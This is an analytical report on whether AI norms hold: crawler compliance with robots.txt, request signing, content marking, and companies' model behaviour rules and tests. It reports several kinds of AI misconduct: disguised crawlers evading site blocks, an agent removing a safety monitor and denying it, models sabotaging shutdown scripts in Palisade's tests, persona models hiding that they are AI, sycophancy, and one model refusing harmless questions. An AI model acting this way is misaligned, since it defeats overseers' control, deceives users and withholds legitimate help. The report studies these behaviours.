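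Site owners can reply that they lose a reader either way. Someone who reads an assistant's summary instead of opening the article may not see the advertisements, subscribe or click on another story. European publishers received one visit from an AI app's users for every 179 visits by AI bots in the first half of 2026, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*. An assistant can also open dozens of pages to answer one question, which puts more load on servers than a person would.

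Perplexity's argument is strongest when the user chose the page. Google's NotebookLM, for example, fetches only the addresses a user supplies as sources, so it acts much like a browser. But if someone asks for the best hotel in Lisbon and the assistant picks 40 sites to read, the user didn't choose any of those pages. The assistant is then doing something closer to crawling, although a person is waiting for the result.

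The argument is also weaker when a rule names an assistant than when it covers every bot. An owner who wrote "User-agent: ChatGPT-User" and "Disallow: /" was clearly thinking of assistants, while one who disallowed all bots with an asterisk may not have been.

An assistant that obeys sites' rules against fetching is at a disadvantage when its rivals don't. If a quarter of the sites a user needs disallow its fetcher, it gives a worse answer than an assistant that reads them all, and the user may switch. This is a temptation problem, so Anthropic's policy of obeying puts it at a greater disadvantage while OpenAI, Google and Perplexity claim an exemption.

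### What TollBit counted

TollBit, a company that monitors bots for publishers, measures how often AI programs visit pages that robots.txt disallows. TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2026) covers 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European, from January to June 2026. On the European sites, about 15 per cent of identified AI page fetchers reached disallowed addresses, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each did so on nearly half of the European sites that had disallowed them by name, with ChatGPT-User doing so on the most sites.

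TollBit counts any request for a disallowed address as a bypass, whatever the bot's operator has promised. Publishers may reasonably want that figure, but it combines requests that break an operator's promise with requests that follow its openly stated policy. OpenAI had withdrawn its promise in December 2025, so it did not break it when ChatGPT-User loaded those pages in 2026.

A low count of violations doesn't prove that a fetcher obeys robots.txt, because it can only violate the file on sites that disallow it. Only 9 per cent of European sites disallow Claude-User, compared with 26 per cent in North America. According to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*, TollBit's previous report, on late 2025, found that AI bots ignored robots.txt about 30 per cent of the time and that ChatGPT-User did so up to 42 per cent of the time. The two reports seem to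 count different things, so the lower figure for 2026 is not evidence of improvement.

TollBit also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells publishers a paywall for bots and offers AI companies licensed access to pages, and both products look more useful if robots.txt is failing. Its sample consists of publishers, and Digiday reports that TollBit's mix of customers might explain why Europe looked worse than North America. The same regional gap in bot traffic did not appear in data from Cloudflare, which runs a large network that delivers and protects websites, or from DataDome, a security company.

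Site owners can increasingly check for themselves whether AI crawlers follow robots.txt. A tool described in Cloudflare's *New Robots.txt tab for tracking crawler compliance* lists the AI crawlers that requested disallowed pages, along with the rule each one broke. Microsoft added similar reports to Clarity, its free website analytics service, in June 2026.

Agents that operate an ordinary browser are much harder to count. *FP-Agent* (2026) tested seven of them and found that Cloudflare's bot detection recognised only one, while the researchers' own system recognised all seven from the way they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate by the security company HUMAN that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew almost 80-fold in a year. That growth started from a low base, and training crawlers still produced about two thirds of AI traffic.

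### Cloudflare's three categories

Cloudflare can refuse a request before it reaches a customer's site, so it doesn't need the bot's cooperation. In July 2026 it let all customers, including those who pay nothing, set separate rules for three kinds of AI traffic. Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, define them by what the bot does:

- Search bots collect pages so that they can answer later questions.
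- Agents act for a person, usually in real time. They include ChatGPT-User and a model such as Claude or Gemini operating a browser.
- Training bots collect pages to train or adjust a model.

According to *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up*, a site owner can choose separately for search bots, agents and training bots whether to allow them, block them everywhere or block them only on pages with advertisements. Cloudflare announced that from 15 September 2026 it would block agents and training bots by default on pages with advertisements, but only for domains new to its network. It would still allow search bots. Lee and Becker reason that an advertisement is a sign that the owner wanted a person to see the page.

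The same announcement put pressure on companies that use one crawler for several purposes. Cloudflare classes Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot as collecting pages for both search and training, so a customer who blocked training would now also block all three unless they opted out of the change. This gives Google, Apple and Microsoft a reason to use separate crawlers for search and training, but a site owner who overlooked the change could lose visitors from search.

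Cloudflare also maintains a list of Verified bots. To join it, an operator must identify its bot honestly and not abuse the access it receives. Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default but admits Verified ones if the site allows their category. Lee and Becker call losing this status across more than 20 per cent of web domains "a deterrent with teeth".

Suppose an assistant company earns an extra $10 million a year by ignoring robots.txt, because its answers draw on more pages. If one newspaper blocks the assistant, the company loses $20,000, which is too little to make it stop, but if Cloudflare shuts the assistant out of a fifth of the web, the company loses $200 million. If compliance brings no other benefit, the rule of thumb *c* ≤ *b* + *qF* implies that a 5 per cent chance of the larger loss is enough to make the company obey.

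Cloudflare used this power in August 2025, when it removed Perplexity from its list after customers complained that Perplexity still reached pages where they had blocked both of its declared bots (Cloudflare, *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*). Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken user-triggered assistants for crawlers. That distinction is relevant to whether robots.txt applies, but it is a poor excuse for disguising a bot to get past a block.

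More sites seem to be turning crawlers away. According to SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026), which uses Cloudflare's data, 38.1 per cent of crawler requests in September 2026 received an error code from the range that covers refusals and missing pages, up from 33.1 per cent in January. Sites explicitly refused 23.8 per cent of requests. The new defaults probably explain little of the rise, since they were due to start halfway through September and cover only new domains.

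### Signed requests

A network operator can punish the right company only if it knows who sent a request, but any program can call itself ChatGPT-User. Sites can check requests against the network addresses that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish for their bots, but they have to keep their copies of those lists up to date.

Web Bot Auth replaces the typed name with a digital signature. It builds on an existing IETF standard for signing web requests and works roughly as follows:

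1. The agent's operator creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one at a fixed address on its own website.
2. Before requesting a page, the agent uses the private key to sign a short statement that includes the site's name, the page's path and an expiry time.
3. It sends the signature with the request, along with the web address that identifies the operator.
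4. The site fetches the public key and checks that it matches the signature.

The programmer Simon Willison found such a signature when he examined a visit from ChatGPT's agent in August 2025. The agent's user-agent line looked like that of an ordinary copy of Chrome, so Willison at first suspected dishonesty. Then he noticed a header naming chatgpt.com and a signature that expired after an hour. The signature covered the URL path, so someone who copied it could not have used it on another page.

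Signing requests makes it much easier to tell who broke a site's rules. If a newspaper's logs contain a request for a disallowed page, validly signed with OpenAI's key, OpenAI can hardly blame an impostor unless someone has stolen the key. But a missing signature proves nothing, because an operator that wants to break the rules can leave it off. So signing helps to catch offenders only if sites treat unsigned agents worse than signed ones.

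Some sites currently treat AI agents worse when they identify themselves. *The limits of Claude's web access* (Saxton, 2026) reports that in small, informal tests in September 2026, CNN's site refused a request that identified itself as Claude but served a normal page to an ordinary request. An operator that often sees this has a reason to hide its agent's identity.

A signature may also identify the wrong party. Some companies rent out browsers that other people's agents control, and the signature then identifies the rental company. Lee and Becker propose that the rental company add a line naming its customer, but the site would have to trust the company to be truthful. US law raises a similar question. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, indicated that under the main computer hacking law a person, not the agent, gains access to a system. Masnick (2026) adds that the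 hard part is working out which person. The ruling fits AI companies' view that an assistant acts for its user, but it doesn't settle whether the user's request overrides robots.txt.

### Applying the six conditions

The table rates the firms that have to comply, which for most of these conventions are AI companies. MCP has two rows because its message format and its security advice create different incentives.

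| Convention | Benefits the firm | Precise | Cheap | Visible breaches | Someone can punish | No agreement hurts the resisting side | Result or forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP, message format | Yes: more tools work | Yes: software can check it | Yes: ready-made code | Yes: the call fails | Not needed | Yes: it must build its own connections | Held |
| MCP, permission before tool calls | Partly: safer, but more interruptions | Partly: only a recommendation | Yes: one question to the user | Partly: users may notice | Partly: users can leave | No: calls go ahead | Probably patchy |
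| AGENTS.md | Yes: agents do better work | No: owners write what they like | Yes: one text file | Yes: owners check the work | Partly: owners can switch agents | Partly: users must repeat instructions | Probably holds |
| llms.txt | Barely: assistants can use search | Partly: a loose format | Yes: one text file | Yes: server logs | No | No: assistants still read the pages | Mostly ignored |
| robots.txt, user-triggered fetchers | No: answers get worse | No: firms dispute whether it applies | Yes: crawlers already read it | Partly: some agents look human | Partly: networks can block them | Partly: only where networks block them | Split |
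| Web Bot Auth | Partly: some sites admit signed agents, others refuse them | Yes: the signature matches or it doesn't | Yes: two keys and a few headers | Partly: unsigned agents can look human | Partly: networks can refuse them | Partly: networks may block unknown bots | Probably spreads among large firms |

AGENTS.md probably doesn't need to be precise, because a language model can follow loosely written instructions and the programmer sees the result. Imprecision does more harm with user-triggered fetchers, because a company can ignore robots.txt without admitting that it has broken a rule.

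There is perhaps a 75 per cent chance that OpenAI and Google will still claim their exemption at the end of 2027. They benefit from it, and a site that objects can usually block their declared fetchers without the companies' agreement. If Anthropic dropped its promise while its rivals had not restored theirs, that would fit the temptation problem. If OpenAI restored its promise with no new law and little blocking by networks, the six conditions would have led to the wrong prediction in this case.

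### How much power the networks gain

Cloudflare's position resembles that of the browser makers who pushed websites towards HTTPS. It can penalise a company automatically, and the company can't easily avoid sites that use Cloudflare. CircleID described an earlier Cloudflare policy as effectively forcing Google to honour site owners' preferences or risk losing large parts of the web.

The power to decide which agents count as trustworthy is also commercially valuable. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* explains that control over access made content scarce, which helped create a market where AI companies pay for it. Cloudflare wants to run part of that market, so unlike an independent standards body, it benefits from stricter blocking. Site owners can change Cloudflare's defaults, but most will probably keep them.

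Large AI companies can sign their requests, apply for Verified status and negotiate if Cloudflare refuses them, but a student running an open-source agent on a laptop may not be able to do any of this. Someone researching a medical condition may have good reasons to avoid an agent that identifies itself. Lee and Becker concede that their system may not work beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable", and suggest developing ways to limit traffic without revealing who sent it.

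Web Bot Auth doesn't itself require a central gatekeeper. Anyone can look up the public keys, so a newspaper could check signatures on its own server and keep its own list of agents it allows. Most small sites will probably let their network provider check signatures and decide which agents to trust.

Legislation could move some of that choice to public authorities. According to TollBit (2026), New York's legislature has passed a Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act, which the governor had not yet signed in early August 2026, and a federal bill with similar aims followed. A law against disguised bots would make it riskier for an agent to omit its signature, even on sites that no large network protects.

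## What AI assistants disclose and how they behave

A website can check the signature on an AI agent's request in a fraction of a second, but someone who looks at a picture online or asks a chatbot for advice has much less information to check. AI companies have promised to mark what their models produce, to publish rules for how their assistants behave, and to report what goes wrong. Anyone with free software can check whether companies keep some of these promises, but others concern private conversations that only the user and the company see.

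### Signed records and watermarks

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a standard for recording where a picture, video or sound file came from. Users see the result under the name Content Credentials. With an AI image generator, it works roughly like this:

1. The generator writes a record stating which program made the image and that it used AI.
2. It calculates a fingerprint of the image, a short code that would no longer match if someone altered the image, and adds it to the record.
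3. It signs the record with a private key and stores it in the image file, along with a certificate that names the key's owner.
4. A social media platform recalculates the fingerprint, checks the signature and decides whether to show a label.

Anyone can delete this data entirely. The Washington Post calls it tamperproof in an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces, but that is true only in the sense that changes are detectable. A screenshot creates a new file without the data, and some platforms discard it when they compress uploads. A picture without the data may therefore be a photograph or an AI image that has lost it.

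A watermark is part of the content. Google's SynthID slightly changes an image's pixels, a video's frames or a recording's sound wave, and the change is supposed to survive compression and cropping, according to *AI Content Labeling Systems Face Their Biggest Test Yet*. People can't see or hear the change, so they need a detector built for that watermark to check for it. The company that owns the watermark usually decides who gets the detector.

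A text watermark changes the choice of words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, describes one method. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, then makes the model more likely to choose green tokens. Readers don't notice the change, but someone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the green tokens.

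Suppose the two lists are equally long. An unmarked passage of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. Fewer than one in 50,000 such passages would contain 130 or more. But a 20-token reply with the same share of green tokens has 13, and about 13 per cent of unmarked replies of that length would have at least as many. Paraphrasing half of the 200-token passage also weakens the evidence, because it lowers the expected count to 115, which about 2 per cent of unmarked passages would reach. A teacher who used 115 as the threshold for 500 honest essays of that length would wrongly suspect about ten students.

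*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic set out in August 2026 how it would mark Claude's text. Some people claimed that watermarks make AI writing worse, but experts rejected this. With a method like the one above, the nudge has little effect where only one word fits, such as the year of a battle. This protects accuracy but leaves hardly any mark in short factual answers.

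### Platforms that don't show the label

C2PA has hundreds of members, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok, but membership is a poor guide to what users see. The Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora and uploaded it to eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real, and viewers had to open the description to find out.

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, has run larger tests. In October 2025, Indicator reported on 516 posts and found that five big platforms repeatedly failed to label AI content. It repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* gives these results:

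| Platform | Share of AI posts labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

Some of the failures look like coordination problems. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* explains that Meta's generator records AI use in one metadata field, while OpenAI and Google use C2PA records. Instagram recognised some of Meta's images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, because they weren't reading that field. A platform could fix this by reading both the field and the C2PA records.

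Incompatible formats can't explain everything. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, yet Indicator found that Meta's generator did not seem to add C2PA records, and Instagram, which Meta owns, came last. Brendan Quinn, who runs IPTC, told Indicator that platforms could implement C2PA "tomorrow" if they made it a priority. He is not neutral, since IPTC promotes these standards, but the work is mostly reading data already in the file. Platforms have little incentive to do it, because a label mostly benefits viewers and the platform may lose advertising money if people scroll past labelled posts.

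David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, went a little too far when he said the results showed that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". Every platform except Instagram had improved since the first audit, and Google had become more consistent about adding records, before any European fine was possible. Companies may have been preparing for laws they knew were coming, as some site owners perhaps did before Chrome's warnings.

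The audits also tested only generators whose makers had promised to mark their output. A fraudster can choose a tool that adds no mark, so the share of all AI content that carries a label is probably lower than in the table. The public cannot easily check for marks that platforms ignore. In August 2026 Indicator looked for AI detectors from 13 companies, found detectors from six, and fooled all but one of them.

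### The European marking code

The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply generative AI to make its output detectable by machine. People and businesses that use AI professionally must visibly label deepfakes. They must also visibly label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and taken editorial responsibility for it.

On 10 June 2026 the Commission published a code of practice with practical steps for both groups (European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026)). Independent experts wrote the code (Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026)). An early draft asked AI companies to combine signed metadata with a watermark, because neither is reliable enough alone.

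Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must obey the law whether or not they sign. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) predicts that the code will become an important reference point for showing compliance. A company that doesn't sign has to persuade regulators that some other method works as well, so signing is attractive even to a company that dislikes the code's details. It is too early to know how well companies comply, since the grace period for older systems ended only on 2 December.

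Article 50 does not require a platform that merely hosts someone else's picture to show a label, because the platform neither supplies the AI system nor uses it. This gap is where Indicator found the most failures. A 2025 amendment to California's AI Transparency Act addresses it. From January 2027, large platforms must tell users about the provenance data they find in a file and must not knowingly remove it.

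### What the companies' behaviour documents require

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each published a document about how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec has gone through eight versions since May 2024. The latest, from 29 October 2026, follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) explains that each principle has one of five ranks. Nothing in a conversation can override a principle at the top rank, Root, but a user can switch off a User-level principle by asking. OpenAI has given up its copyright in the Model Spec, so rivals may copy any of it.

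Anthropic published the current version of Claude's constitution in January 2026. It relies more on character and judgement than OpenAI's Model Spec, which consists mainly of rules for action. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thinks the October revision widened that contrast, because OpenAI removed passages on loving humanity and being curious as matters of style. Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* runs to 37 pages and is due to guide its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*).

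Anthropic has the most specific rule about disclosing that an assistant is an AI. A business may give Claude another name and personality, but Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. The word "sincerely" allows Claude to play a human in a story if the user sets one up and asks it to. OpenAI's honesty value requires a model to be truthful about what it knows and does (Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026)). Microsoft (2023) promised to design its systems to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. Several laws now also require this disclosure.

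Claude's constitution requires it to always refer people to emergency services or give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk, even if the business that deployed it would prefer otherwise. OpenAI has extra principles for users aged 13 to 17, such as involving a trusted adult when their safety is in question. Under its new Spec, models should encourage users of all ages to connect with other people and should not replace those relationships.

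**Avoiding flattery.** *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models should not tell people what they seem to want to hear. A user can ask for a one-sided argument, but the model should not assume that the user wants one. Anthropic asks Claude to avoid flattery and not to encourage people to rely on it in ways that don't serve their interests.

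The three companies agree most closely on requiring models to accept correction and shutdown. OpenAI's October revision added a Root principle that its models must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or stop them, even when a model is confident that the people are wrong. A model may object through proper channels, but it may not hide information, evade monitoring or interfere with people's control over future models. The August version only told models not to make avoiding shutdown a goal. Claude may likewise refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it may not resist correction through lies or sabotage. Microsoft's draft ranks human control above finishing a task, and its models must fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026).

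AI companies didn't need a standards body to agree on this rule, because a model that resists its developer endangers that developer's own systems first. Each company therefore wants the rule whatever its rivals do. But training a model to accept monitoring only makes that behaviour more likely, whereas an engineer who programs a crawler to read robots.txt can expect it to do so. In October 2026, about a week before the new Spec came out, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

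### Tests that compare rival assistants

Researchers have tested all four kinds of conduct on models from several companies, mostly in 2025. Diep's *Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs* (2025) tested 16 freely downloadable models by instructing them to act as human professionals and then asking where their expertise came from. At the first question, the models disclosed that they were AI 31 per cent of the time when playing a financial adviser, but less than 4 per cent when playing a neurosurgeon. Disclosure rates ranged from 3 to 74 per cent across models, and bigger models did not reliably disclose more often. Instructing the models to play humans made this a harsh test, but a business could easily write the same instruction.

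McBain and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Thirteen clinicians had rated how risky a direct answer to each question would be. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the questions in the highest risk group. For questions one risk level lower, ChatGPT gave direct answers 78 per cent of the time, Claude 69 per cent and Gemini 20 per cent. Gemini was more cautious, but it also refused harmless questions about statistics. The companies had evidently converged on how to handle the clearest cases but not the middle ones, where a refusal can also leave someone without help.

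*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. Anthropic found flattery in 38 per cent of Claude's real conversations about spirituality and 25 per cent of those about relationships, according to a passage that Willison quotes. The two studies measured different things, so their results can't show how Claude ranks against its rivals.

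In *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* (2025), Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would soon switch off. The table shows how many times in 100 runs each model sabotaged the shutdown script.

| Model | Told to allow the shutdown | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 7 | 79 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 9 |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 3 |

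The models in the second column weren't disobeying any instruction, so some of the sabotage may only reflect a strong tendency to finish the problems. The seven cases in the first column are harder to excuse. Companies have since replaced all the models in the table, so the results are better evidence of how much rival assistants can differ than of which one behaves best now.

### Why conduct is harder to check than a file

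Judging an assistant's behavior in a conversation takes more context than checking whether a crawler fetched a forbidden page. In one of the new Spec's examples, a user who once asked ChatGPT to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. OpenAI counts both a flat refusal and placing the order immediately as violations, the latter because it ignores the earlier request. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception. An outsider who saw only the last message would have no reason to object to the order.

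Models' answers also vary from one run to the next. Suppose an assistant falsely claims to be human in one of every 200 conversations where someone sincerely asks. A tester who holds 100 such conversations has a 61 per cent chance of seeing no false claims, and needs about 600 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. If the company changes the model the following week, the tester has to start again.

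A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. The October Spec tries to prevent one form of this by telling models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even if a task looks like a simulation. OpenAI says it can measure safety properly only if models behave the same way in training, testing and use. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since direct effects can be real too.

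A shared public test could solve part of the problem. An independent body could write several hundred conversations, run each many times through the products people use, and have trained judges score the replies against published criteria. It would publish the results by company and model version. The test could start from the acceptable and unacceptable replies that OpenAI already publishes side by side. For example, OpenAI (2025) approves of giving out a mayor's office number but not the mayor's personal one in the October 2025 edition. Mowshowitz complains that many of the newest examples have obvious answers, so a useful test would need harder ones.

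Companies would train their models to pass the test. P3P went wrong in a similar way, when websites sent Internet Explorer whatever codes got past its filter. The testing body would therefore have to keep some test conversations secret and replace them regularly. It could also check scores against samples of real conversations, but companies would have to cooperate and users' privacy would have to be carefully protected.

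Publishing a behaviour document helps even without such a test. OpenAI wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that AI needs "a clear public framework" for its behaviour. Once a rule is public, a user who sees a model break it can point to the exact passage. The legal risk to OpenAI is probably small, because it is hard to accuse a company of a false promise when it admits that its models don't always follow the rules.

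### What companies report about themselves

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as security testing, watermarks and public reporting. Nine more had joined by July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues used a detailed scoring scheme to assess public evidence that each company had kept the commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest at 83 per cent, but the average was a little over 50 per cent. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

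The study counted only what companies had disclosed, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its models and kept its security measures secret for good reasons. Outsiders can't tell such a company from a careless one. The commitments had the weaknesses that King and Lenox found in the chemical industry's programme: companies got good publicity as soon as they signed, and nobody had to check what they did afterwards.

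Developers disclose even less about agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which researchers at several universities published in February 2026, examined 30 widely used agents. The developers of 25 disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and 23 had no public results from outside testers. Of the 13 agents with the most autonomy, only four came with any safety evaluation of the agent itself. Developers often build agents on another company's model and may rely on that company's tests, but those tests can't cover the tools and permissions that the agent's developer adds.

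Some companies report their own failures. By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Anthropic has also published a disclosure about Claude and website restrictions. These reports are valuable because outsiders could hardly have discovered some of the incidents. But they don't allow a comparison between companies, because a company with 19 published cases may have worse agents than a rival that has published none, or it may have better monitoring and more candour.

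All AI companies would learn from a full set of incident reports, but each is tempted to withhold its own because publishing them gives journalists and competitors material to use against it. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, with fines of up to $1 million for violations. The rule mainly covers cases involving death, injury or a risk of catastrophe, so reporting remains voluntary for most of the smaller incidents that could serve as early warnings.

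### Whether users reward good behaviour

One view is that these norms will spread because customers want them. A bank that uses an assistant to answer its customers doesn't want the assistant to lie or delete files, and the bank can require tests for this in its contract. Complaints from individual users sometimes work too. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days after many users complained about its excessive praise.

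The opposing view is that competition for users' attention erodes the norms, and the same episode supports this view too. *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong*, a copy of a Verge article on techyes.pages.dev, reports that OpenAI had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Comparisons with real users had looked good before the launch, and only some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway.

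Cheng and colleagues found the same preference in experiments with 1,604 people. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

The two views are compatible if users reward flattery except when they notice it, in which case they punish it. Suppose an assistant earns $10 billion a year, and mild flattery keeps enough users to add 1 per cent, or $100 million. A scandal would cost the company $500 million. If the chance of a scandal is 5 per cent, the expected penalty is $25 million, which is less than the gain from flattery, so under the rule of thumb *c* ≤ *b* + *qF* the company keeps flattering. If a respected public test raised the chance to 25 per cent, the expected penalty would be $125 million, and the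 company would stop.

Business customers are better placed than individuals to enforce good conduct, because they can measure whether an assistant did its job. They have less reason to care about harm to outsiders, such as people who receive a persuasive but misleading sales message. AI companies also watch one another, and some reserve the right to relax their safety rules if a competitor releases a dangerous model first. Uuk reports that in July 2026 the EU's AI Office told companies they could invoke such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with evidence.

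### Which norms can hold unaided

The table applies the six conditions to the companies that have to comply. It separates AI companies, which add marks, from social media platforms, which are supposed to show them.

| Norm | Benefits the firm | Precise | Cheap | Visible breaches | Someone can punish | No agreement hurts the resisting side | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI images and video | Partly: it reassures business customers | Yes: C2PA defines the record | Yes: free software exists | Yes: anyone can inspect a file | Yes: the EU can fine | Yes: the duty applies anyway | Probably holds among large firms |
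| Showing labels on platforms | Barely: viewers gain most | Partly: several formats | Yes: the data is in the file | Yes: testers can post marked files | Partly: California can from 2027 | No: unlabelled posts stay up | Patchy, then better |
| Admitting to being an AI | Partly: it avoids scandal but can cost sales | Yes: a yes-or-no question | Yes: one sentence | Yes: anyone can ask | Yes: several laws apply | Yes: the duties apply anyway | Probably holds for well-known assistants |
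| Helping a user in crisis | Yes: failures bring lawsuits | Partly: middle cases are disputed | Partly: it needs expert testing | Partly: conversations are private | Partly: families can sue | Partly: lawsuits come anyway | Probably holds in clear cases |
| Avoiding flattery | No: users like it | No: it depends on context | No: ratings reward the opposite | Rarely: users seldom notice | No | No: flattery continues | Probably erodes |
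| Accepting shutdown | Yes: developers need control | Partly: "authorised" can be unclear | No: training gives no guarantee | Partly: mainly to the developer | Partly: large customers can leave | Yes: its own systems are at risk | Companies will keep the rule, models less reliably |
| Reporting incidents | Barely: rivals gain from the lessons | No: each firm decides what counts | Yes: a written report | No: outsiders rarely know | Partly: only for grave cases | No: silence continues | Needs a law |

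Having AI assistants accept shutdown is the convention most likely to survive without outside pressure, at least as a goal companies work toward. Responding decently to a user in obvious crisis comes next, although companies face some outside pressure here from the fear of lawsuits and from California's companion chatbot law, which requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Marking AI output depends on laws to get companies to add the marks and on gatekeepers to make them effective, since a mark that no platform displays helps few people. Neither laws nor gatekeepers push companies to keep their assistants from flattering users.

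There is perhaps an 85 per cent chance that Google, OpenAI and Meta will all put a machine-readable mark on nearly all the images their main tools make by the end of 2027. There is closer to a 50 per cent chance that at least four of Indicator's five platforms will label 80 per cent of such images by then, because that depends on how strictly California enforces a new rule. There is about a 70 per cent chance that independent tests will still find leading assistants endorsing users' conduct clearly more often than people do. These estimates are less certain than those for crawlers, because a company that wants to stop its model flattering people may not know how, and a better training method could greatly reduce the problem even if incentives stay the same.
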